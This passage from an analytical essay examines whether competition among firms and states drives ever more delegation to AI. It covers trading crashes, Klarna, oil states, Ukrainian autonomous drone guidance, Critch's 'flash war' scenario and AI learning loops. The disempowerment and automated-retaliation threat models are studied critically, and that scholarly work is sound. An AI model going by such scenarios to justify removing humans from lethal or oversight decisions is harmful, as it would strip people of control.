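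Speed matters so much because of how the exchange ranks orders, a rule its managers chose. Elsewhere in finance, a millionth of a second is worth nothing. Pension trustees choosing a fund manager for the next ten years are not in a race, and they still make that decision themselves.

### Who paid for delegating badly

On 6 May 2010, an American investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the firm used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The sale took about 20 minutes. The firm's only other sale of similar size in the preceding year, which used traders and several programs that took price and time into account, had taken more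 than five hours.

Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume of trading, so the selling program sold faster. Within minutes, the main American share indices had fallen by several percent, on top of losses earlier in the day. The futures exchange's system halted trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Many trading firms' systems had meanwhile paused automatically, and their staff still made the important decision of whether to carry on.

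Firms faced little penalty for bad delegation that day. More than 20,000 share trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their level a few minutes earlier, some at a penny or less, and the exchanges cancelled them after the close. Investors whose programs had sold at absurd prices got their shares back. The exchanges' rules thus removed a penalty that would have given firms a reason to delegate more carefully.

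Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, installed new trading software in the summer of 2012. A technician missed one of eight servers, and nobody checked his work. On 1 August the old code on that server started sending orders without stopping. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight had made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and had lost more than $460 million. Staff had received automatic emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The exchanges cancelled only a few of the trades. Knight needed a rescue from investors within days, and a rival took it over the following year.

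The rival was Getco, which specialised in high-speed automated trading. So careless delegation drove one firm out of the market, and its business passed to another that delegated at least as much. This kind of selection can lead firms to delegate more carefully without delegating less. It rewards firms for keeping people on the tasks that make automation safe, such as checking an installation or reading an alert, as long as failures are expensive and the firm that caused them bears the losses.

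### A firm that took work back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a firm reversing course on delegating work to AI. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, the work of 700 full-time staff, and had cut resolution time from 11 minutes to under 2. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person.

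The reversal was partial, because the assistant went on handling most enquiries. Customer service is also easy to hand back to people. New staff can learn the work in weeks, so the ratchet that traps a firm without steel buyers barely operates, and customers notice bad service quickly. Klarna's announcements are its own account, and it had reason to make them flattering both times. Still, Klarna moved toward a better level of delegation by giving some work back to people, as the control loop would predict if the most profitable level for its customer service was lower than the one it had chosen.

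Premise 2 is therefore too broad, because the reward for delegation depends on the task. Delegating a decision is most reliably profitable where speed decides who gets the business and mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. It is least profitable where customers miss dealing with a person. A firm that delegates every decision to get ahead will often be worse off than a rival that picks its tasks well. The pressure to delegate remains, because the set of tasks worth delegating grows as models improve and firms find ways around their human bottlenecks. But the market rewards firms that delegate those tasks and keep the rest, and nobody has yet measured which large decisions about investment, products and people are worth delegating.

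## Rivalry among states

States also compete with one another for territory, influence and investment. Proponents of the disempowerment argument use this rivalry to explain both why states came to serve their populations and why they might stop.

### Why rulers bargained with their subjects

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known account of how war shaped European states in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). Rulers fought one another almost constantly, and wars became more expensive. To fight them, rulers needed taxes, recruits and supplies from people who could hide their grain, desert or revolt. Rulers therefore conceded assemblies, courts and legal rights in exchange for money and men, and they hired officials to collect both. In Tilly's account, states that served their people were mostly an unplanned by-product of preparing for war.

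Building on Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues count mass schooling among the results of rivalry among states, because states needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. They add that even dictators need people to staff the army and the police, and those people can refuse orders. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped shooting at demonstrators in Bucharest and changed sides, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the same day.

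Suppose a ruler values a ban on protest as much as 4 units of revenue. If he imposes it, some people will emigrate, work less or hide their income, and total taxes from people will fall by 10%. If people pay 70 of the state's 100 units of revenue, the ban costs him 7 and he drops the idea. If AI companies pay 80 units and people only 20, the ban costs him 2 and the same ruler goes ahead.

Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry to push states toward the second case, because countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation would fall behind countries that give more power to AI. They cite MacInnes and colleagues (2024), who argue that an apparently beneficial technology can make people worse off if it makes unequal states more competitive.

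Kulveit and colleagues also list two incentives for states to adopt AI that don't depend on foreign rivalry. AI could make administration cheaper, and AI officials, if rulers can control them, would not take bribes, build up their own followings or object on grounds of conscience. A dictator with no foreign enemies would still want such officials, so a government's automation of its police is weak evidence for competitive pressure, just as a monopolist's use of AI for invoicing is.

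### States that live on oil

Some governments already need their taxpayers less than others. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets its income mainly from outside the domestic economy, usually from oil. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as their example of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens. They don't test the claim, but other researchers have.

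Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for income and other differences. Low taxes and generous spending appeared to explain part of this by reducing the demand for representation. Oil-dependent governments also spent more on their security forces.

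Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such comparisons confuse the effect of oil with the effects of other differences between countries like Saudi Arabia and Denmark. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found that countries generally did not become less democratic as their oil and mineral income rose. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy without an elected parliament before anyone found oil there, so oil can't have caused that.

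Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's effect changed partway through the long series. Until the 1970s foreign companies owned most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry, and Andersen and Ross found that oil made dictatorships less likely to become democracies from that point on. This fits Tilly's logic, since oil can free a government from depending on its taxpayers only once the government receives the money. But it also means the evidence for the effect comes mostly from a few decades and a few dozen countries.

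Studies inside single countries avoid some of these problems. In an experiment in a district of Indonesia, Laura Paler led some people to think of the local budget as their own taxes and others as a windfall from outside. The tax group was more willing to monitor the budget and to act against the incumbent. In Brazil, the federal government pays municipalities more once their population passes certain thresholds, so towns just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike apart from the money. *The Political Resource Curse* (Fernanda Brollo, Tommaso Nannicini and colleagues, 2013) found more corruption and less educated candidates for mayor in the towns that received more.

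Outside money seems to weaken accountability somewhat, mainly where it was already weak. Norway was a long-established democracy when it found oil in the North Sea in 1969, and it remains one. Oil seems to have helped existing dictatorships last, while few democracies have collapsed because of it. The states that lead in AI include both democracies and dictatorships.

The comparison with oil states understates the possible effect of AI in one respect. Oil revenue replaces taxes, but an oil state still needs people as soldiers, police and officials. AI might replace all of them, and nobody has observed a state in that position. But a government that lives on taxes from AI companies would have to keep those companies from moving abroad, whereas a country can extract oil without good universities or courts. The companies would gain leverage that citizens had lost, and some of what they wanted,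 such as reliable courts, would also benefit citizens.

Rentier states also show that a state can serve its citizens well without giving them influence. Citizens of Qatar pay no income tax and receive free schooling and health care, but they can't vote out their ruler. Their situation is close to relative disempowerment, and much of what they receive depends on the ruler's goodwill.

### How often states die

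If rivalry favours states that need people less, it could do so by elimination, as stronger states conquer weaker ones. The most famous figures on this come from Tilly's work. Europe had about 500 independent political units in 1500 and twenty-odd in 1900, according to Theopolis Institute's *State-formation* (2011), a short essay on a book that Tilly edited in 1975. The historian Siep Stuurman, discussing Tilly's 1990 book, gives a longer series, from more than 1,000 units around the year 1000 to about 30 in the twentieth century. A fall from 500 to 25 in 400 years is an average decline of about 0.75% a year.

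War accounts for less of this consolidation of states than the figures suggest. Rulers also merged states by marriage, inheritance and purchase, as when Ferdinand of Aragon married Isabella of Castile. *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016) follows every European state from 1100 to 1790, using boundaries traced from historical maps. The median state shrank over that period from about 15,100 square kilometres to about 300, an area smaller than modern Malta. The average grew from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790, but only because a few states became very large. This is hard to square with the view of many historians that cannon, fortresses and large drilled armies made small states impossible to defend from the fifteenth century onward, because the typical state should then have grown.

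Small states also lasted longer. Among states that had survived for a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. The paper found no sign that this changed during the military revolution. It argues that small states survived because wealth mattered more than size. Fifteenth-century Venice collected 60% more revenue than France, and a rich town could hire a mercenary captain and his men for a season. The paper also argues that urban growth caused small states to form, using as evidence chance variation in climate that made some areas better for growing grain and so for feeding towns.

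The method of counting affects these results. When two brothers divided the German county of Nassau in 1255, the paper counts two states instead of one, so inheritance reduces the size of the typical state without any fighting. Its data also stop just before the largest wave of eliminations. Napoleon and the diplomats who redrew the map after him reduced the several hundred territories of the Holy Roman Empire to a confederation of 39 by 1815, and German and Italian unification absorbed most of the remaining small states by 1871. Elimination was therefore most severe in the age of mass conscription, when a state's power depended heavily on how many soldiers it could raise.

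Before the age of mass conscription, rulers with money could fight without relying on their own people. If AI-controlled weapons replace conscripts, states would be able to do so again.

Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) covers the period since 1816. About a third of the roughly 200 states that existed at some point in that time ceased to exist, about three quarters of them violently. Before 1945, a state died violently roughly every three years. Since then, violent state deaths have almost stopped. The clearest exceptions are South Vietnam, which the North absorbed in 1975, and Kuwait, which Iraq annexed in 1990 and held for about seven months.

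The rate of violent state deaths gives a rough estimate of how fast conquest selects among states. Between 1816 and 1945 the world had about 50 states on average, and each had about a 0.7% chance of dying violently in a given year. Since 1945 it has had about 150 on average, and two violent deaths in 80 years put that chance at about 0.02%. If conquest struck only states that delegated little to AI, an assumption very generous to the argument, half of those states would be gone in about a century at the earlier rate and in about 4,000 years at the later one.

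The lull might end, since neither of its proposed causes is certain to last. Fazal attributes it largely to a norm against conquest that the United States helped to enforce, while others credit nuclear weapons. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was an attempt to subdue an entire country. Dan Altman found in a 2020 study of territorial conquest that states kept seizing small pieces of territory after 1945 even as they stopped conquering whole countries. A state can also survive a serious defeat but lose a province, its government or its independence in foreign policy. Still, the past 80 years provide very little support for an argument that relies on elimination to reshape the world's states within decades.

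### Copying a rival

Instead of being eliminated, states can adapt by copying successful rivals, which scholars of international relations call emulation. In the Price equation, this falls under change inside the units. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the standard statement, remarked that few states die while many firms do. He still expected rival states to grow alike, because each fears falling behind and so copies the weapons and methods of the most capable.

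Japan is the textbook example of a state that copied its rivals before they could conquer it. After American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, Japanese leaders expected Europeans to overrun Japan as they had other Asian countries. In the early 1870s they introduced compulsory schooling and conscription. They modelled the navy on Britain's and the army first on France's and then on Germany's. By 1905 Japan had defeated Russia. Copying brought about in roughly 35 years a change that might have taken centuries if it had depended on weaker states being eliminated. In line with Tilly's account, a government that needed literate soldiers also came to need some consent. Japan elected its first parliament in 1890, though only about 1% of the population could vote.

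Michael Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that a military innovation spreads quickly when it is cheap and requires little reorganisation, and slowly when it is expensive or disrupts how an armed force works. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required new kinds of training and command, so few navies built a fleet around them, although they clearly worked well. If Horowitz is right, states are likely to copy a cheap AI component for an existing weapon within months, but to be much slower to replace an officer corps or a tax office with AI, because the people who would have to carry out the change would lose by it.

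Copying alone also stops increasing delegation to AI once the other states catch up with the leader. If the leading state delegates 60% of its decisions to AI and the others delegate 20%, copying may bring the others up to 60%, but no further unless the leader delegates more. The argument therefore also needs a reason for the leader to keep delegating more. Mutual fear between two leading states could be one, since each would try to get ahead of the other. Delegation in the rest of the world would then depend on the rivalry between those two.

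Armies also get much poorer feedback than firms. Hammer Co. learns within weeks whether faster quotes win orders, but most armies go decades without a major war, so their commanders copy what they believe won the last one. After Prussia defeated France in 1871, many countries adopted Prussia's conscription system and its general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned for war. Several, including the United States, also copied its spiked helmets for parades. States can therefore copy delegation that brings no advantage, as firms can, but they take longer to find out that it doesn't help.

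Rivalry over investment gives more regular feedback. In Critch's production web, countries that lose business to places with looser rules either relax their own or lose significance. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep their people in charge, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. Both claims are conjectures. Countries already compete for investment through low taxes and light regulation, yet the countries with the highest taxes are mostly rich, so this pressure has not been strong enough to make states alike.

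Emulation therefore explains how delegation could spread among states without conquest, and it makes rapid spread likely for cheap military uses. It is much less clear whether delegation would also spread to the parts of the state that make rulers depend on their people, because the pressure there is weaker and the resistance is stronger.

### Soldiers and votes

The other half of the claim is that states gave people rights because they needed soldiers. If that is wrong, replacing soldiers with machines should matter less.

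In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the armies of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that railways did most to make mass armies possible, because trains could move and feed millions of men. Missiles and other precise weapons later reversed the trend by making large concentrations of troops less useful and easier to destroy. The era in which great powers needed millions of soldiers lasted roughly a century and was ending long before AI.

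Scheve and Stasavage have also studied what citizens gained from military service. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016) and earlier papers, they compare countries that mobilised for mass warfare, defined as having at least 2% of the population in uniform, with countries that stayed out. During the First World War, the countries that mobilised raised taxes on the rich far more. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage attribute this to a fairness argument common at the time, that if the state conscripted poor men's sons, it should also conscript rich men's money. They also found that extending the vote had, by itself, little consistent effect on inheritance taxes, so on taxation, at least, military service seems to have won people more than the vote did.

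These studies are good evidence that mass armies changed what governments did for people, but they concern taxes on the rich rather than political rights, on which the record is mixed. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, two years after it introduced conscription. Swedish campaigners for the vote used the slogan "one man, one vote, one rifle". But Prussia had conscription from 1814 and until 1918 kept a system that gave more weight to the votes of the rich. Switzerland relied on a mass militia but didn't give women the vote in national elections until 1971. New Zealand had done so in 1893 without a war prompting it.

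Bakka (1996), in *Elements in a Theory of State-Building*, tested Tilly's ideas on four states, two that lasted and two that did not. Around 1740 the Dutch Republic, governed by an assembly, had as many soldiers per inhabitant as Prussia, governed by an absolute king. Both survived because they had institutions that could turn wealth into military power. Bavaria, which did not last, was also nominally an absolute monarchy, but its old representative body still controlled taxes and kept them low. Its army never exceeded 20,000 men, and it depended on French subsidies. Four cases can't prove much, and Bakka counts the Dutch as continuously independent although France annexed them from 1810 to 1813. Still, the comparison shows that military rivalry rewarded states that could raise money and troops, whether an assembly or an absolute king governed them. Rivalry gave the people who supplied the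 money and troops something to bargain with, but it did not by itself make states representative. Whether people won rights also depended on other things, including how well they had organised.

The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, France phased out conscription between 1997 and 2001, and Germany suspended it in 2011, but none of them took the vote away from anyone as a result. Rights that people won partly by serving as soldiers have outlasted conscription. This is evidence against a rapid loss of rights, but all three states still needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and officials, so it doesn't show what would happen if those needs disappeared as well.

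### A drone without its pilot

In the war in Ukraine, military rivalry has led armies to hand a decision to AI. Both sides use small, cheap explosive drones, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers by radio into a vehicle, a trench or a single soldier. To stop them, each side broadcasts noise on the same frequencies, and the picture and controls often fail in the last few hundred metres, as the drone nears the jammer or drops behind trees and hills. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of these Ukrainian drones failed to reach their targets.

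Engineers responded by fitting drones with a small computer that can finish the attack. The pilot flies the drone toward the target and marks the target on the screen. A vision model then follows it from frame to frame and steers the drone toward it, even if the radio link fails. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. In July 2025 the company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 such kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract, and that drones fitted with them could hit moving targets up to a kilometre away.

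The pilot still chooses the target and delegates only the steering. But once the link is lost, he can't call off the attack, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target or a soldier raises his hands. This is a small delegation by the crude measure used so far, but it matters a great deal to the people nearby. Some weapons appear to go further. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself.

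In a report on Ukraine's AI-enabled warfare for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar (2025) wrote that autonomous guidance raised drones' success rate from between 10% and 20% to between 70% and 80%, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. Such figures come largely from people who build or use the systems, and they probably describe good conditions. But even much smaller gains would justify the cost. If a drone costs $500 and the guidance kit $200, pilots with a 15% success rate and no kit spend about $3,300 on drones for each hit. With the kit and a 75% success rate, each hit costs about $930.

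Without jamming, a plain drone would be cheaper than one with the kit if pilots could hit more than about 54% of their targets by hand. In this example, then, the enemy's jamming makes delegation worthwhile, and developers did not have to persuade the armies that AI was the future.

The model on a drone does not learn in flight, because it has to run on a cheap chip and the drone normally explodes within seconds of using it. Pilots' units and drone makers collect footage, developers retrain the model or adjust its software, and the next batch of drones carries the new version. According to Bondar, Ukrainian developers favour small models trained on small datasets, partly because they can retrain them quickly as conditions change. Observers of the war usually estimate that a working answer to a new countermeasure takes weeks to a few months. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Ukraine's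 new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, planned to let allies train their own models on Ukraine's combat data, which includes millions of hours of drone footage.

Premise 3 holds here, because a model that never changes in use still gives an advantage to the side that delegates to it. Premise 1 holds only briefly, because each side examines the other's wrecked drones and copies whatever works. Horowitz's theory would predict this quick copying, since the equipment is cheap and a unit can use it without changing much else.

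But jamming also led to a solution that keeps the pilot in charge. From 2024 Russian units, and later Ukrainian ones, flew drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries the pilot's commands, which radio jamming cannot disrupt, and gives the pilot a clear picture until impact. The spool uses weight that could have gone to explosives, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the range. Even so, both armies have used these drones in large numbers. Military rivalry strongly favoured getting around jamming, but it favoured removing the pilot only where fibre worked less well than autonomy.

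These drones have not reduced Ukraine's need for its people either. It lowered the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25 in 2024 and has been short of infantry throughout. Drones have also created work for pilots, repair crews and volunteers who raise money for parts. In July 2025 the government pushed through a law that stripped two anti-corruption agencies of their independence. Crowds protested in several cities, soldiers among them, and parliament restored the agencies' independence nine days after the president had signed the law. European governments, whose money keeps the Ukrainian state running, had also objected, so the state's dependence on soldiers and its dependence on foreign money both pushed it to reverse the law. This is an unusually clear case of Tilly's bargain, in the country that has gone furthest in using drones.

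### When minutes count

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch imagines a "flash war". Two countries each build an AI system that watches the other's weapons, and each threatens to destroy the other completely if its system detects an attack. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, one of them malfunctions, and everyone dies. In the other version people read the warnings and have public orders to retaliate, and the same malfunction also kills everyone. Critch concludes that the cause is a system in which countries deter threats with threats, whether people or machines carry out the last step. He adds that slow wars leave more time for somebody to make peace, though he thinks a long war between ever larger robot armies could also kill everyone.

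The two versions have the same outcome only because the people in the second one obey. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that an attack would begin with so few and correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. An automatic system with the same data and Critch's instructions would have retaliated. A person in the loop is useful to the extent that he has the authority and time to reject the system's warnings.

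Rivalry shortens the time people have to check a warning of attack. Suppose an officer needs eight minutes to check a warning against other evidence. If the enemy's missiles take 30 minutes to arrive and the system detects them after three, she has 27 minutes. If the enemy moves its missiles close enough to arrive in ten minutes, she has seven, which is too few. Her government must then either retaliate without the check or accept that the enemy might destroy its own missiles on the ground. A country that shortens its rival's warning time therefore gives the rival a reason to replace the officer, and even a frozen model could do her job.

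This pressure is weaker than the pressure on drone pilots for two reasons. First, a wrong decision by a drone loses one drone and perhaps kills strangers, while a wrong decision to launch nuclear weapons would probably destroy the country that made it, so a government has a very strong reason to keep checking. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Second, the officer's deadline depends on the kind of weapon she is guarding. Missiles in fixed silos are lost if nobody launches them in time, but missiles on a submarine the enemy can't find are safe for much longer, so a government that relies on submarines can let a person take all day to decide.

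## What model learning adds when organisations do the adapting

Armies in Ukraine have got better at using AI even though the model on each drone does not change during flight, because developers and officers do the learning. Whether premise 3 holds more widely depends on how much this kind of learning can achieve.

### Four learning loops

A learning loop is a cycle in which the results of one round change the next. Suppose Hammer Co.'s AI agent keeps promising Monday deliveries to a builders' merchant that is closed on Mondays. If the model learned on the job, its weights would change after the first complaint. If the model is frozen, the agent can write a note and read it before the next order. The developer can also collect such mistakes from many customers and train a new version that asks about opening hours, or a manager can add that question to the order form.

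| Loop | Where the lesson ends up | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level learning | Weights of the model in use | Minutes or hours, in experiments |
| Written memory and tools | Notes, files and programs outside the model | Seconds to hours |
| Retraining | Weights of the next version | Weeks to months |
| Redesign of work | Permissions, procedures and jobs | Usually months to years |

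*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October 2026. That is about one new model every month or two, although customers wait longer for a release.

Redesigning work is usually slower. The software company that He and colleagues studied needed ten months to double its output of code changes. But a supplier can sometimes redesign its customers' work overnight. According to The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026), Anthropic announced that from 14 August its programming agent, Claude Code, would by default use a built-in classifier to approve most actions instead of asking subscribers for permission before each one. Subscribers who kept the new setting delegated more from that day, whether or not the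 model had improved.

The redesign of work is the only loop essential to the argument. If nobody widens the model's permissions, delegation stays at the same level however good the model becomes. The other loops change how much is worth delegating, and how soon.

### Changing which part learns

Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes reach the same result no matter who carries out the steps, and one can argue that the result also doesn't depend on which part of the organisation learns. After any of the four corrections, Hammer Co. no longer needs a clerk to catch the Monday mistake. The manager then has one less reason to keep people on that task, whether the lesson is stored in the model, a note or the order form.

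A test on puzzle games gives this some support. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games from ARC Prize, an organisation that measures how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying moves. People can solve every game, and the score reflects how many moves a model needs compared with a typical human player.

ARC Prize ran OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, a harness being the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. In the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it had chosen to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it used compaction, which shortens a long record into a summary. The weights were the same in both. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

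| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. In the cases both harnesses solved, the adapter runs used about half as many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes).

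OpenAI had already found the cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra are consistent with it.

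Memory can also take the form of programs. In a third harness, where Astra could run code, it wrote tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, then added rules for combat, and later wrote a program that modelled the moving patrols. The weights did not change, but by the end the system had information about the maze that it had lacked at the start.

Researchers have also obtained similar results by updating a model's weights. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the previous year's contest, describes systems that refined an answer to each puzzle over many rounds of feedback. Some entrants refined a program or the instructions around a commercial model. Others trained a network of only 7 million weights from scratch and achieved competitive results.

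However, retraining raised these scores more than the talk of harnesses suggests. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. Moving from Sol to Astra added 55 points, and the better memory then added 37. OpenAI also says that it trains its models to work with retained reasoning, so the memory helps partly because earlier training prepared them to use it.

The games also differ from office work in having fixed rules and a clear end, and the lessons in these tests lasted for one game. ARC Prize itself says the games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. A firm's agents would have to keep useful notes for years and discard outdated ones.

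Learning does not always lead to more delegation. Klarna learned that it had delegated too much of its customer service to AI, and gave some of that work back to people.

### Where a frozen model's advantage ends

In the story of Hammer Co., one unchanging model made 10% of the firm's decisions in the first year and 60% in the fourth. This is possible only if the model could have handled that 60% from the start and the managers hadn't yet let it. If the model had been good enough for only 30%, the firm would have gained on its competitors by handing over that many decisions and lost ground by handing over more.

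Put the firm's decisions in order, from those best suited to the model to those least suited. The weekly gain from delegating one more percentage point of them is

a − bq

where q is the share already delegated, a is the gain from the first point and b is the amount by which the gain falls with each further point. Suppose a is $900 and b is $30. The gain reaches zero at q = a/b = 30%, which is the stopping point. Up to there, delegation earns Hammer Co. a total of $13,500 a week. If the firm delegated 60%, losses on the unsuitable decisions would cancel the whole gain.

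The reward for each further step shrinks as a firm approaches 30%. A firm that stops at 25% gives up only $375 a week, less than 3% of the total. Few firms would notice the difference, and no rival would drive them out of business over it, so competitive pressure alone might leave many firms some way short of 30%.

Suppose the developer releases a better model that adds $300 a week to the gain at every point. The stopping point moves from 30% to 40%, and the total gain rises from $13,500 to $24,000. Delegation grows by a third, but the advantage over a firm that doesn't delegate grows by nearly four fifths. Retraining therefore affects both how much firms delegate and how strong the competitive pressure to delegate is.

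Firms can also move the stopping point without a better model. If the model fails at 20% of decisions only because it doesn't know which customers pay late, the firm can give it a list of them. If it fails because the firm sells 400 varieties of hammer, the firm can cut the range to 40. These changes can fix only failures caused by how the firm has arranged its work.

The point at which delegation stops rising also depends on how skilled the staff are. Suppose a frozen model picks the best steel supplier 70% of the time, an experienced buyer 80% and a new recruit 60%. Once the experienced buyers have retired, the model is better than any buyer left. This loss of human skill is the strongest reason to think that delegation could keep rising with a frozen model.

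How fast a firm approaches its stopping point depends on the organisation. As in the earlier control loop, Hammer Co. starts with 10% of decisions delegated and closes a quarter of the remaining gap each year. The table compares it with a firm that closes half, showing the share of decisions delegated after five years if the stopping point starts at 30%.

| | Stopping point stays at 30% | Rises 10 points a year | Rises 20 points a year |
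|---|---|---|---|
| Firm closes a quarter of the gap each year | 25% | 45% | 62% |
| Firm closes half of the gap each year | 29% | 60% | 86% |

If the model doesn't improve, an organisation that adapts faster gains almost nothing, because it only reaches the same level of delegation sooner. If the share of decisions worth delegating rises by 10 percentage points a year, doubling the speed at which the organisation adapts has about the same effect as doubling the speed at which the model improves. The slower firm also falls further behind what its model could do each year. After five years of this improvement, it delegates 45% of its decisions, although delegating 80% would be profitable.

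This gap may explain a puzzle the economist Noah Smith raises on his blog Noahpinion. He thinks AI has overtaken people on most mental tasks, yet the world "remains much the same". Slow organisations could produce that result, but so could models that are worse at real work than at tests.

### What retraining did between 2024 and 2026

Nobody has measured the stopping point for a whole economy, but the nonprofit METR has tracked something related by giving AI models software tasks and recording how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Each model is frozen when METR tests it, so the differences between successive models come mainly from retraining.

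According to BestHub's *AI Is Accelerating AI*, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 3 could do a four-minute task in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 a 90-minute task a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 a 12-hour task a year after that. The length of task doubled about seven and a half times in two years, or roughly once every three months. None of these models learned on the job. If AI had stopped improving in March 2024, organisations would have had a tool for four-minute tasks, and no amount of reorganisation would have enabled it to do 12 hours of programming.

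The exact figures are uncertain. METR's January 2026 table, which uses a revised set of tasks, gives Sonnet 3.7 a time horizon of one hour instead of an hour and a half. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because the set contains too few longer tasks. The tasks are also well-specified software work, which suits AI better than negotiating with a steel supplier.

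Reliability matters more for the stopping point. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success for that model, with an upper limit of over 20 hours that METR attributed to noise. At 80% success the horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, so retraining had hardly changed the length of task the model could usually complete, despite the large gain at 50%.

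Whether a firm should delegate at 50% reliability depends on the cost of failure. Suppose a five-hour task costs $300 in wages, an AI attempt costs $10, and a programmer needs half an hour, or $30, to check it. If the attempt fails, a person does the task from scratch. Delegating then costs $40 plus half of $300, or $190 on average, which is less than the $300 in wages. But if nobody can tell a good attempt from a bad one, and a bad one causes $1,000 of damage, delegating costs $510 on average, so the firm keeps its programmer.

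Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 found the same pattern in ordinary use, with Claude's success rate falling as the time a person would need for the task rises. When the report weighted the tasks in each occupation by Claude's success and by their importance to the job, Claude was proficient in large parts of some jobs, such as data entry and database design. A single stopping point for a firm is therefore an average over jobs whose stopping points differ widely, and retraining may move some of them a long way and others not at all.

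### Can models that don't learn on the job replace staff?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, has made the best-known case that the stopping point is low for models that can't learn at work. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he called continual learning, the ability to keep improving through experience, a huge bottleneck. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.

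Patel challenges almost exactly the situation that premise 3 describes. He disputes the claim that today's systems would transform the economy more than the internet did even if all AI progress stopped. He thinks large companies have held back because it is hard to get ordinary human labour out of these models, not because their managers are stodgy. He had some experience of this, having spent perhaps a hundred hours building small AI tools to help produce his podcast.

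Patel compares a firm that tries to improve a frozen model by rewriting its prompts to a teacher giving saxophone lessons. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends him away and writes instructions for the next student, who has also never touched the instrument. However good the instructions become, no student ever learns to play. On his account, people are useful mainly because they build up knowledge of the job and correct their own failures.

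Solving this with a longer memory, so that a model could reread everything that had happened at work, may not be practical. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), Patel objects that the amount of text a model can consider at once would have to grow from 2 million tokens to something like a billion, and that the computing required by the standard method grows with the square of the length. Five hundred times as much text would then need 250,000 times as much computing.

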